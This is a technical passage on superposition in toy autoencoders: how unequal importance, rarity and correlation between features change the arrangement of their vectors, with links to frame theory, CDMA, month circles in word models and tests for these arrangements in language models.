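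When importances are equal, the squared errors of McGrath's merged solution for dense data (both weights near 1/√2) add up to (x_1 − x_2)^2/2. On average this is p/3 − p^2/4, which equals the loss from dropping one feature and outputting its average. McGrath's model has no bias, so it can't output an average for a dropped feature, and dropping one gives a loss of p/3. Merging therefore beats dropping in that model only because the bias is missing.

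The merged solution also has the same loss as the digon at p = 4/7. At the triple point (r = 1, p = 4/7), a model with a bias therefore has four quite different solutions with a loss of 0.109: the digon, the merged pair, and dropping either feature. It isn't surprising that trained models near this point reach different solutions.

### Which features share

The two-feature calculation extends to larger models if the features have equal densities and share dimensions only in digons of unit vectors. Each feature in a digon then adds p^2/6 times its own importance to the loss, regardless of its partner. The total loss is therefore lowest when the least important of the stored features share dimensions and the most important each have a dimension to themselves.

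Elhage and colleagues saw this order in a model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. On dense data, the model stored the top five features in perpendicular directions. As the data became sparser, antipodal pairs appeared first among the less important features, and the most important ones were the last to change. A model with 80 features, 20 dimensions and a ratio of 0.9 behaved in essentially the same way.

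The formula p < 4r/(2 + 5r), applied one feature at a time, gives the density at which each new digon should appear in the smaller model. Here r is the importance of the newly stored feature relative to that of the feature that stops having its own dimension.

| Newly stored feature | Feature that loses its own dimension | r | Worthwhile below p = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 5th | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 7th | 4th | 0.34 | 0.37 |
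| 8th | 3rd | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 9th | 2nd | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 10th | 1st | 0.04 | 0.07 |

After the tenth feature, every dimension holds a digon, and any further feature creates positive interference. On the sparsest data, Elhage and colleagues saw all the stored features in superposition, along with positive interference and negative biases. The last rows of the table are the least certain, because a pentagon or another shape might become worthwhile before the last digon does.

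The published diagram for three features in two dimensions follows the same logic. Two features have importance 1 and the extra one has importance r. If r is below 1, the extra feature should share a dimension with one of the others, and the boundary is the same as before. If r is above 1, the other two should share a dimension and the extra feature should have its own. The two share below p = 4/7, however important the extra feature is. The calculated diagram leaves out the triangle, in which all three features share. This omission doesn't affect the result on very sparse data, because at unit length and zero bias the triangle's loss is at least an eighth higher than the best digon solution's for every value of r.

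### Rare features and unimportant features

Dropping a rare feature or an unimportant one adds little to the loss, but the two have different effects on a feature that shares dimensions with them.

Suppose two equally important features have densities p and q, with q the smaller. In a digon they clash only when both are active, which adds pq/3 to the loss. Dropping the rarer feature adds q/3 − q^2/4. The digon is better whenever

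p + 3q/4 < 1

As q approaches zero, this becomes p < 1. A feature that occurs once in a million inputs is still worth storing opposite a common one, because it interferes with the common feature's output just as rarely. But an unimportant feature with the same density as its partner is active at the same time as the partner in a fraction p^2 of inputs, however little its own error matters, so r must exceed about p/2.

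Frequency also affects which features are best paired, whereas importance alone doesn't. The loss from a digon is proportional to the product of its two features' densities, so the best pairing joins the most common feature with the rarest. For example, if two features with density 0.1 and two with density 0.01 are stored in two dimensions, pairing like with like gives a loss of 0.0034, while pairing each common feature with a rare one gives 0.0007.

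If a model stores at most two features per dimension, rarity alone is no reason to drop one. With more than two per dimension, some feature vectors must meet at acute angles, and adding another feature forces the others into a worse arrangement, which affects even inputs where the new feature is inactive.

### The pentagon experiment

Elhage and colleagues gave five features in a plane an importance of 1 and a density of 0.05, which produces a regular pentagon, and then changed the density of one feature. When that feature was more common than the rest, the others moved away from it. When it was rarer, its neighbours moved closer to it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model stopped representing it and arranged the other four features as two digons.

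The one-active loss explains the direction of the stretching. Let the varied feature have ρ times the density of the others. A positive overlap between two ordinary features causes interference when either one is active, so it adds loss in proportion to 1 + 1 = 2. A positive overlap between an ordinary feature and the varied one adds loss in proportion to 1 + ρ. When ρ is below 1, the loss can therefore be reduced by widening the angles between ordinary features and narrowing the two angles next to the varied feature.

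The switch to digons is harder to explain. Suppose first that the pentagon stays regular, with unit vectors and no bias. Each active feature leaks into two neighbours, with an inner product of c = 0.309, so the pentagon's one-active loss is p(4 + ρ) × 2c^2/3. Two digons have no one-active loss except ρp/3 for the dropped feature. The two are equal at

ρ = 8c^2/(1 − 2c^2) = 0.94

On this calculation, the model should drop a feature that is only 6 percent rarer than the others. In the experiment the switch came at a ρ of about 0.4.

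The bias, not the stretching, accounts for most of the difference. If the vectors keep unit length and the model has no bias, choosing the best angles moves the switch by less than 0.001. In the plots of Elhage and colleagues, the trained pentagons lie off the unit circle because their vectors compensate for a slightly negative bias. With the best length and bias that Chen and colleagues found for a regular pentagon, its loss with one active feature falls to a quarter, and the calculated switch falls to 0.20.

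That is too low, because inputs with two active features favor the digons. Of the six pairs that four ordinary features form, only two interfere in two digons, and the six together contribute 0.67 p^2 to the loss. In the pentagon with a bias, the same six pairs contribute about 1.47 p^2. Including these inputs at the experiment's density raises the estimate of the switch to about 0.35.

| What the calculation includes | Switch at ρ = | Times rarer |
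|---|---|---|
| Unit length, no bias, one active feature | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Best length and bias, one active feature | 0.20 | 5 |
| Same length and bias, two active features as well | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Trained models | about 0.4 | about 2.5 |

The third row still assumes a regular pentagon. Allowing the pentagon to stretch would lower its loss a little and move the calculated switch slightly further from the observed one. The agreement is still good for a calculation that ignores inputs with three or more active features, and the published figure is also approximate.

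The experiment suggests that moderately unequal features distort a shape without destroying it, until another shape has a lower loss, at which point the model should jump to that one. Elhage and colleagues found this promising because features in real networks are almost certainly unequal, but they wrote that they were far from a full theory of the unequal case.

### Vectors of prescribed length

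Frame theory has a complete answer to a related problem, in which the lengths a_1, …, a_n of the vectors are fixed in advance and only their directions are free. A tight frame with these lengths exists in m dimensions exactly when

m × (largest a_i^2) ≤ Σ_i a_i^2

Casazza and Lynch (2015) list this among several equivalent conditions and credit the theorem to a 2006 paper by Casazza, Fickus, Kovačević, Leon and Tremain. *Physical laws governing finite tight frames* (Casazza, Fickus and colleagues, 2003) describes how the same five derived what they called a fundamental inequality for tight frames by treating the vectors as a physical system that settles into its lowest-energy state.

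Feature dimensionality shows why the condition is necessary. In a tight frame, the frame operator has a single eigenvalue λ = Σ a_i^2/m, and feature i has dimensionality D_i = a_i^2/λ. Since D_i cannot exceed 1, a_i^2 cannot exceed λ.

When the condition fails, the natural substitute is the arrangement with the lowest frame potential (the sum of the squared eigenvalues). *Frame completions with prescribed norms* (2016) is part of the work on such substitutes. The largest eigenvalue is at least the largest a_i^2, because the longest vector contributes that much in its own direction. The arrangement with the lowest potential therefore has its largest eigenvalue equal to the largest a_i^2, so no other vector can overlap with the longest one, which has a dimension to itself. The same test then applies to the remaining n − 1 vectors in m − 1 dimensions.

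Three vectors in a plane with squared lengths 4, 1 and 1 can't form a tight frame, because m = 2 times the largest squared length is 8, and the sum is only 6. This can also be shown geometrically by doubling the angle of each vector and replacing its length with its squared length. The original vectors form a tight frame exactly when the new ones, laid end to end, return to the starting point. Here the new vectors have lengths 4, 1 and 1, which can't form a triangle because 4 is greater than 1 + 1.

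The best arrangement puts the long vector on one axis and both short ones on the other. The eigenvalues are 4 and 2, and the frame potential is 4^2 + 2^2 = 20. A tight frame would have eigenvalues of 3 and 3 and a potential of 18. The dimensionalities are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The frame potential is the same whether the short vectors point in the same direction or in opposite directions, but a ReLU model would favor opposite directions.

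The same problem arises in CDMA radio systems, where many users transmit on the same band at once and each has a signature sequence that lets the receiver separate the signals. Users correspond to features, a user's power to the squared length of a feature's vector, and the length of the sequences to the number of dimensions. *Optimal sequences and sum capacity of synchronous CDMA systems* (Viswanath and Anantharam, 1999) derives the highest total data rate for users with unequal power limits, and the sequences that achieve it. A user is "oversized" if their power exceeds the average power per dimension, which is the same inequality as before, and each oversized user gets a sequence orthogonal to all the others.

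### Why importance is not length

In the ReLU model, it is only partly right to treat importance as length and conclude that a sufficiently important feature violates the inequality and gets its own dimension. Importance multiplies a feature's error but doesn't change the output that would make the error zero. The model should output x for a feature of strength x whether its importance is 1 or 100, and this requires a vector of length close to 1. In the digon example above, a tenfold difference in importance changed the two lengths by only about 3 percent relative to each other.

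With three features in two dimensions, the lengths are therefore all close to 1, so the inequality holds easily and frame theory would allow an equilateral triangle. On sparse data, however, the model should give the most important feature its own dimension and let the other two share the second. The dimensionalities are then 1, 1/2 and 1/2, the same as for vectors with squared lengths 4, 1 and 1, but for a different reason. The important feature gets its own dimension because the loss weights errors on it more heavily, not because its vector is too long to fit into a tight frame.

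### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues treat unequal features as a problem of dividing m dimensions among the features, where feature i gets a share D_i of at most one dimension. If extra dimensionality never increases the loss and every division is achievable, then at the best division, moving a little dimensionality from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. All features with D_i strictly between 0 and 1 must therefore have the same marginal benefit, which is the fall in loss per unit of additional D_i. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this common value at D_i = 1, and nothing if its marginal benefit is below it even at D_i = 0.

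This explains why D_i is exactly 0 or 1 for many features. Dividing a dimension among several features can be worthwhile if the marginal benefit falls as D_i grows. If the marginal benefit rises, the best division gives each feature either a full dimension or none.

For their quadratic model, which has to predict Σ_i v_i x_i^2 for features with mean 0 and variance 1, Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem completely. The marginal benefit of feature i is

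2 (‖w_i‖^2/D_i)^2

Equal marginal benefits therefore mean that ‖w_i‖^2/D_i is the same number, λ, for every feature that shares. For an arrangement that uses the whole budget, this ratio is an eigenvalue of the frame operator, so all the sharing features can belong to one tight frame. The best division is

D_i = [(k − 1) v_i/λ − 2]/(k − 3)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. Here k is the kurtosis, the average of x_i^4, and λ takes whatever value makes the D_i add up to m. Sparse features have a high kurtosis. If an active feature is uniformly distributed around zero, k = 9/(5p). When k is 3 or less, features never share, so for this distribution sharing requires a density below 0.6.

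Now let one feature have coefficient V in the target and the others 1. The special feature gets a full dimension when

V ≥ (k − 1)(n − 1)/[(k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)]

and the model drops it when

V ≤ 2(n − 1)/[(k − 3)m + 2(n − 1)]

For six features in three dimensions at a density of 0.05, k is 36. The model drops the feature when V is below 0.09, gives it its own dimension when V is above 2.3, and has it share dimensions with other features in between. These coefficients aren't directly comparable with the importances I_i of the ReLU model, because the loss from dropping a feature grows with v_i^2.

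On very sparse data, the upper boundary approaches V = (n − 1)/(m − 1). In that limit of the quadratic model, the squared length of every stored feature equals its coefficient v_i. A tight frame of all n vectors then requires mV ≤ V + (n − 1), which rearranges to V ≤ (n − 1)/(m − 1), the same boundary. Frame theory therefore correctly predicts which feature gets its own dimension in this limit.

### The ReLU model keeps its digons

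Scherlis and colleagues also trained both kinds of model with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) activations, and plotted the D_i of one feature as its importance and the sparsity varied. In their own model, D_i rose steadily from 0 to 1 across the region where the feature shared dimensions with others. In the autoencoder of *Toy Models of Superposition*, it stayed close to 1/2 over a large area, which they attribute to digons. With six features in three dimensions, the feature kept sharing even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but with six features in five dimensions it did not.

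The contrast follows from the number of dimensions. Five dimensions can hold six features with a single digon, and two ordinary features can form it, so a feature only slightly more important than the rest can have its own dimension. In three dimensions, six features need three digons. Giving one feature its own dimension then means either dropping another feature or arranging the other five as a pentagon in a plane. By a rough calculation, neither is worthwhile until the feature is about 55 times as important as the others at a density of 0.01, or about 17 times at a density of 0.05.

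Unequal features in a digon split its one dimension unequally. If their lengths are a and b, their dimensionalities are a^2/(a^2 + b^2) and b^2/(a^2 + b^2), which add up to 1. For the lengths calculated earlier, 1.006 and 0.975, the dimensionalities are 0.516 and 0.484. Unequal features therefore turn the line at 1/2 in a plot of D_i into a narrow band.

### Unequal sparsity in a larger model

Only some of the results on tight frames by Ivanov and colleagues carry over to unequal features. The theorem about saturated capacity depends only on W, so it holds for any importances and densities. The fixed-point argument for symmetric tight frames assumes equal sparsity, because it relies on the loss staying the same when two features trade places, and the loss changes if one of them is rarer.

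Ivanov and colleagues provide only thin evidence on whether unequal features saturate the budget in practice. Their appendix on non-uniform sparsity consists of one sentence and a set of plots for a model with 1,024 features and 256 dimensions, with sparsities from 0.1 to 0.9. They report the same linear relation between D_i and squared length as in the main experiment, but they give no measure of fit, and the plot captions are still placeholders. Even the sparsest of these features is active in one input in ten, so the plots do not cover the sparse data on which pentagons and antiprisms form. A linear relation also would not identify the shapes, because it holds exactly for any digon, however unequal its two lengths, and for any feature with a dimension to itself.

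Guo and colleagues provide better evidence about large models with power-law frequencies, but those models spread interference over many features and do not form small blocks. The pentagon experiment remains the clearest test of small blocks of unequal features, but it varied only one feature at a time.

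## Correlated features

When thirty dimensions hold sixty independent features as digons, it doesn't matter which features are paired. But real features are rarely independent. For example, fur and ears often appear in the same photograph, while fur and chimneys rarely do. Such correlations change the best pairing and sometimes the best shape.

### A separate cost for every pair

Take two features with density p, and let κ be the probability that one is active when the other is. Independent features have κ = p. Features that always occur together have κ = 1, and features that never do have κ = 0. With unit vectors, zero bias and strengths uniform between 0 and 1, the pair adds to the expected loss

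- (2/3) p c^2 if the inner product is c, with c positive
- (1/3) κ p g^2 (2 − g) if the inner product is −g, with g positive

Only the second expression contains κ, because a negative overlap does damage only when both features are active.

The loss reduces to a packing problem only if every pair of features at the same angle contributes the same loss. If κ varies from pair to pair, no single energy function on the sphere describes the problem, and swapping two features' vertices changes the loss even though the polytope stays the same. Guo and colleagues account for this variation in their digon calculation, where the interference loss is proportional to the probability that both features are active.

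*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines an "effective interference" between two features. For unit vectors and features that are 0 or 1, it is the cosine between the features' directions multiplied by the probability that both are active. It is zero for features that never occur together, even if they point in the same direction. This understates interference in the toy model, where a feature that is active alone still produces a false signal at the output of any feature that shares its direction.

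### Two features that always occur together

Suppose two features are always active together, with independent strengths x and y, and have only one dimension to share. The table gives the loss each time they are active, for sparse data and zero bias.

| Code | Length of each vector | Loss per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1 | 2/3 |
| One feature dropped | 1 and 0 | 1/3 |
| Digon | 1 | 1/3 |
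| Digon, best length | 1.22 | 0.29 |
| Same direction, best length | 0.71 | 1/12 |

The last row is McGrath's merged solution, in which both outputs are (x + y)/2. Its squared errors average 1/12. No other readout of the sum could do better, because by symmetry the best guess for either strength is half the sum.

The code in which a feature and its partner share a direction is the worst in the table when the vectors have length 1 and the best when they have length 1/√2. At the shorter length, each feature contributes half of its own output and its partner contributes the other half. The packing problem fixes the lengths at 1, so it excludes this shorter code.

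Merging can give a lower loss even when the features don't always occur together. On sparse data, the merged code has an expected loss of p(1/3 − κ/4), and the digon with unit vectors has κp/3, so merging is better when κ is above 4/7. For independent features κ equals p, so this threshold matches the density of 4/7 at which the merged pair and the digon had equal loss earlier. Correlated features can exceed the threshold no matter how rare they are. If features are either 0 or 1, merging causes no loss when both are active, and the threshold falls to 1/3.

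### The original experiments

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes experiments with two kinds of feature set. In a correlated set, one random draw determines whether the features are all zero or all active. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature, chosen at random, is active at a time. Elhage and colleagues trained several models with two hidden dimensions on each kind and plotted the representation vectors.

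With two correlated pairs, the members of each pair ended up perpendicular, so each feature was opposite a member of the other pair. This arrangement has a lower loss than making each correlated pair a digon. A digon made of two features that always occur together adds loss whenever they are active, which comes to 2p/3 across both digons. A digon that joins features from different pairs adds loss only when both pairs are active, which reduces the total to 2p^2/3. At a density of p = 0.05, the second total is a twentieth of the first.

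With two anticorrelated pairs of features, the members of each pair were represented in opposite directions, forming two perpendicular digons. Members of a pair are never active together, and perpendicular pairs don't interfere with each other, so this arrangement has no loss on any input.

Three correlated pairs do not fit in a plane without positive interference. The models arranged the six features as a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Elhage and colleagues note that models do not arrange six independent features this way. The next table compares three arrangements when one pair is active and the bias is zero.

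| Arrangement of three pairs | Loss at unit length | Loss at best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagon, partners opposite | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Triangle, each pair merged | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| Hexagon, partners side by side | 0.208 | 0.056 |

Placing partners side by side lets them reinforce each other, so their vectors can be shorter. It also partly cancels their effects on the other four outputs, because a feature that gets a positive signal from one partner gets a negative signal or none from the other. In some runs a pair still merged into a single direction, which Elhage and colleagues attribute to a failure of optimization. The last column supports this explanation, since merging all three pairs gives a loss 50% higher than the hexagon's.

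*Toy Models of Superposition* summarizes these results as an order of preference. Correlated features go in perpendicular directions if there is room, and close together if there isn't. With even less room, they collapse into their principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. For a correlated pair a and b, this is (a + b)/√2, the merged code.

### Local orthogonal bases

A larger model had ten hidden dimensions and twenty features, split into two sets of ten correlated features. The vectors within each set were nearly perpendicular, so they formed what Elhage and colleagues call a local almost-orthogonal basis.

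For equal features and very sparse data, one can work out the whole arrangement. When only one set is active and the bias is zero, the model can recover ten independent strengths exactly only if their vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so they form a basis of the hidden space. To avoid false signals, each vector of the other set must have only zero or negative coordinates in this basis. The vectors of that second set must also be perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Because none of their coordinates are positive, no two of them can have a nonzero coordinate in the same position. With ten vectors and ten positions, each vector therefore has exactly one nonzero coordinate, which is −1.

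The result is ten digons, each joining a feature from one set to a feature from the other. Packing theory also predicts ten digons for twenty independent features, so correlation doesn't change the shape here and only restricts which features can be paired. The octahedron that formed during training with two sets of three features is the same arrangement in three dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks behave similarly, the features active on a narrow kind of input might not be in superposition with one another. Principal component analysis (PCA) could then find those features when applied only to such inputs, even though it fails on the data as a whole.

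### Collapse to principal components

To see how superposition gives way to PCA, Elhage and colleagues returned to three correlated pairs in two dimensions and varied the density.

| Density p | Result |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair collapsed |
| about 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair collapsed |
| about 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs collapsed |
| about 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs collapsed |
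| above about 0.5 | Closest to PCA |

The loss with one active pair explains only the first row. On denser data, two or three pairs are often active together, and their signals have to share the same two dimensions. The collapse probably happens because a pair's sum contains most of its signal. The mean squared strengths of the two features add up to 2/3, made up of 7/12 from the principal component and only 1/12 from the difference between the features. Dropping the differences therefore loses little signal and leaves more room for the sums.

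### Do different models learn the same arrangement?

Elhage and colleagues also wanted to know whether separately trained models would group the same features. If the groupings were random, comparing models would reveal neurons that respond to unrelated features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in a related model that compresses evidence for several classes into a few dimensions and must pick the class with the most evidence. The model has no ReLU and trains on a classification loss, so the test is not a direct replication. With seven classes in two dimensions and uncorrelated inputs, the arrangement of the class vectors varied widely between random seeds. When the inputs of two classes were always active together, their vectors became perpendicular, but the rest of the arrangement still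 varied. When the inputs of neighbouring classes around a cycle tended to be active together, every model put the classes in the same order.

The similarity made adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it, more likely to work across models. In this set-up, an attack depends only on the inner products between vectors. Attacks designed for one model also worked on another in 5 percent of cases with uncorrelated inputs, 33 percent with paired inputs and 98 percent with cyclic ones.

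### Packing with weights

In some models, correlation changes the packing problem by giving some pairs of features more weight than others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a linear readout of unit vectors, with features that are positive or negative and a loss that counts errors only on active features. The expected loss is then a sum of squared inner products, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often its two features are active together. If the weights were equal, this sum would be the frame potential apart from a constant.

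For three features in a plane, the weights a, b and c of the three pairs determine how the best code arranges the vectors. Doubling all the angles turns the problem into one about triangles. The vectors lie on three different lines if lengths of 1/a, 1/b and 1/c can form a triangle. Otherwise, the two features that occur together least often share a line, and the third lies on the perpendicular line. Equal weights give three lines 60 degrees apart, as in the equilateral triangle. In the example of Shi, Han and colleagues, the weights are s, 1 and 1 − s, where s is a varying probability. The triangle rule reproduces their finding that, as s increases, two features stop sharing a line at s = 0.382 and two start sharing one again at s = 0.618.

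Co-occurrence can affect the optimal code independently of frequency. In a construction with twice as many features as dimensions, all features are equally frequent, and each has one partner with which it never occurs. Every optimal code puts exactly these partners on the same line. Changing which features never occur together therefore changes which ones share a line, even if each feature's frequency stays the same.

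This loss excludes inactive features, so its value doesn't depend on whether partners point in the same or opposite directions. The ReLU autoencoder also has to keep inactive outputs at zero, so partners that never occur together have to point in opposite directions.

### A circle of twelve months

In all these examples, features that occur together interfere as little as the space allows, unless it is very tight. That does not account for some arrangements seen in language models. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points to features for the days of the week, which form a circle, and to clusters of related features, and argues that superposition alone does not explain them. (An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, is a tool for extracting features from a trained network.)

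In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues at Imperial College London set out to explain such arrangements with the same ReLU autoencoder and more realistic correlations. They began with twelve artificial features that stand for the months. For each input, they drew an angle θ close to that of a random month. Month k then had value 1 with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(β cos(θ − θ_k) + b)))

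and value 0 otherwise, where θ_k is the month's own angle. Neighbouring months are therefore often active together, and months half a year apart hardly ever are.

They trained this model and a linear one without the ReLU, each with different numbers of hidden dimensions, m. The linear model learned the top m principal components, which placed the months around a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model learned the same circle. With six to ten, it formed digons instead. With twelve, it gave every month its own direction.

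The switch at six follows from how they generated the data. If we ignore the small random shift in the angle, their default settings of β = 5 and b = −2 make each month active in about 36 percent of inputs. Opposite months are active together in only 0.5 percent, compared with 13 percent if they were independent. The table compares the loss of the linear model with that of a ReLU model that pairs opposite months and replaces any month that doesn't fit with its average.

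| Hidden dimensions | Linear model | Digons of opposite months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Digons become much better with six dimensions, which is enough to fit all twelve months. With five, the two solutions are nearly tied, and a ReLU model can do somewhat better than the linear model while keeping the circle. For independent 0-or-1 features, a digon is better than dropping one feature and outputting its average only at densities below 1/3. The months are denser than this but still form digons because opposite months so rarely occur together.

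### Interference that helps

The circle works because interference can carry part of the signal. In the packing account, the interference at output i is noise. But if the data vary in at most m independent directions, the best linear model reconstructs every input without error. When each feature is measured from its mean, the bias drops out and the interference at output i must equal (1 − ‖w_i‖^2) x_i. The other features therefore supply the part of x_i that a short w_i leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and use "linear superposition" for features whose vectors overlap but whose values a linear readout can still recover.

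In the simplest case, two features are always active together with equal strength, and each supplies half of its own output and half of the other's. When their strengths differ, the missing second principal component produces the loss of 1/12 in the merging example. Real data are in between, with most of the variance in a limited number of directions. The interference then contains useful signal along with some error, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of the error. Constructive interference and filtering can therefore work together in one model.

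Prieto and colleagues also explain why weight decay favors the linear solution. If a model stores n features and relies on the ReLU to filter interference, each vector needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n. In the PCA solution, W^T W is the projection onto m directions, which has trace m, so the squared lengths add up to only m. In the merging example, the totals are 2 for the digon and 1 for the merged pair.

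With 10,000 features and 800 dimensions, the totals are 10,000 and 800. But the two solutions reconstruct equally well only if the data lie close to an m-dimensional subspace. When features are independent, a model can also reduce its total to m by storing m of them and dropping the rest, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues saw with ordinary weight decay. So although weight decay penalizes long vectors, sharing dimensions is a better response than dropping features only when the features are correlated.

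### Ten thousand words

For more realistic data, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common ones such as prepositions. Each input covers twenty consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for each word that appears in them and a 0 for the rest. The set-up, which they call Bag-of-Words Superposition, has about 1.6 million training inputs. Its features and their correlations are known, unlike those in a language model.

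With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters, such as sports, verbs and proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they reappeared when training included weight decay, as the norm argument predicts. The clusters were seen in two-dimensional maps designed to keep similar vectors close together, and two other mapping methods gave similar results. The science cluster had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology.

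The months again formed a circle in their top two principal components, this time in a model with 1,000 dimensions. A linear decoder recovered 98 percent of their variance even though no two month vectors were perpendicular, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with. For example, December adds to the output for Christmas, but the months' contributions nearly cancel when all twelve appear in a text.

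The reconstruction of some rarer words depends heavily on the other words in the input. When "Beatles" is the only word, the model hardly reconstructs it. In real texts, the model recovers more than half of the word's variance, and the other words improve its reconstruction in 81 percent of the texts that contain it. If related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU keep the output for "Beatles" low. A packing that minimized overlap would remove the inner products through which other words improve the reconstruction.

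The mechanism differs between words. Prieto and colleagues tested the model with 800 dimensions, using half of a word's variance as the threshold for recovery. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The remaining words, more than half of the vocabulary, fell below the threshold. As the hidden space grew, the month vectors became perpendicular, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are less frequent, still formed an ordered structure.

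Words with less than 30 percent of their variance recovered still formed clusters by meaning, so a meaningful arrangement is not evidence that the model recovers its features well. The model may place a rare word near the words it usually appears with before it has the capacity to represent the rare word itself.

The main results also held for a second text collection, OpenWebText, where the days of the week formed a circle. A small two-layer transformer, trained to list the words that had appeared so far in a text, arranged the months in a circle and formed similar clusters.

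### Why the months form a circle

Prieto and colleagues observed that the circle in the weights matches the circle in the data. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved where it comes from in word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They assume that the co-occurrence of two months, after correcting for how common each is, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The matrix of these statistics then has the same entries in every row, shifted by one place each time. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest pair of waves has the largest eigenvalues after the average, and it puts month k at

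(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12))

which is a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions.

The months form an association scheme, with one class for each number of steps between two months. The pairs of waves are its strata. A linear model keeps the strata in which the data vary most, whether or not the resulting points are well separated. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the symmetry argument from cycles to other groups.

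Karkada and colleagues then removed all the statistics on how often months occur with each other. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from other seasonal words, such as "ski", which occurs more often with December than with August. Many such words together fix the positions of the months, but a handful of strongly seasonal ones was enough to recover the order.

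The loss from a single inner product depends on how often its two features occur together, but the best position for a feature can depend on thousands of other features, which complicates any explanation in terms of pairs.

### Structure without correlation

A circle or a map can also appear when no inputs are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to identify which of eight directions leads from one US city to another. Every combination of inputs occurred only once, so co-occurrence could not have produced any structure. The first network still represented the numbers in circles, and the second represented the cities as a map.

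They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity the network needs for its task, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. Plotting latitude against longitude gives a map, and plotting an angle's sine against its cosine gives a circle, even if the quantities have perpendicular directions and nothing is in superposition.

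To check that the networks used these quantities, they removed either the directions that carry them or everything else.

| | City directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The networks rely mainly on fewer than 10 percent of the directions. Packing theory doesn't apply to these circles because the points on them are values of one or two features rather than separate features that have to fit in the same space.

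Prieto and colleagues propose comparing an arrangement of features with how those features co-occur. If the two match, superposition is the likely explanation, and if they don't, value-coding features are. When Karkada and colleagues removed the statistics on pairs of months, correlations with other words still produced the months' circle. The test would favor value-coding features in this case because the months' co-occurrence would no longer match the circle, so the comparison has to include indirect correlations too. Both explanations can also hold at once, since a language model could learn a circle from its data and then use it to calculate dates.

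### What survives of the packing account

Correlation between features disrupts tight frames less than it disrupts spherical codes. The vectors of the PCA solution form a tight frame, so their D_i sum to exactly m even though many of the vectors lie close together. In the smallest case, each member of a merged pair has a D_i of 1/2, as does each member of a digon.

Spherical codes still predict the shape when the model has enough dimensions to keep features that often occur together perpendicular, as with the two sets of ten features, and when the months have six or more dimensions. In these cases, correlation determines which features occupy which corners. The prediction fails when the model has too few dimensions to keep such features perpendicular and the data vary mainly in a few directions, because short, overlapping vectors then reconstruct the input better than well-separated ones.

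In their survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the feature distribution and the training objective, so correlation alone does not determine which case applies. Stevinson and colleagues call it an open question whether networks filter interference or use it, and Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. For data with a known distribution, one can compare the loss of the PCA solution with that of the best packing, as in the table for the months.

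In a trained model, the signs of the inner products are more informative than D_i. If the model avoids interference between features that often occur together, their inner products are near zero, and the large negative values belong to pairs that rarely occur together. If it uses constructive interference, the inner product rises with how often two features occur together, and is clearly positive for the pairs that do so most often.

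## Checking for these arrangements in language models

In the toy model, each column of W belongs to a known feature. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers need a substitute. One is the output layer's token vectors, where each token is a word or piece of a word. Another is the set of directions that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activations. Researchers can also skip individual features and examine only the eigenvalues of weight matrices.

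### What each arrangement would look like

The table shows what to expect from n unit vectors in m dimensions. The last two columns assume that n is much larger than m. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product after scaling both to length 1.

| Measurement | Small polytopes in many orthogonal blocks | ETF | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines of one vector with the others | Nearly all 0, with a few large ones such as −1 or −1/2 | All about ±1/√m | Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 1/√m |
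| Square of the mean absolute cosine, divided by the mean squared cosine | Near 0 | 1 | 2/π, or 0.64 |
| Eigenvalues of the frame operator | A few repeated values, such as 3/2 and 2 | All n/m | Between about (n/m)(1 − √(m/n))^2 and (n/m)(1 + √(m/n))^2 |

The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. If the tokens' vectors pointed in random directions, the cosines between them would have a standard deviation of 0.036, and the lowest of the 1.26 billion cosines would be about −0.22. The cosines within digons, triangles and tetrahedra are all −1/3 or lower, so even a few of these shapes would stand out.

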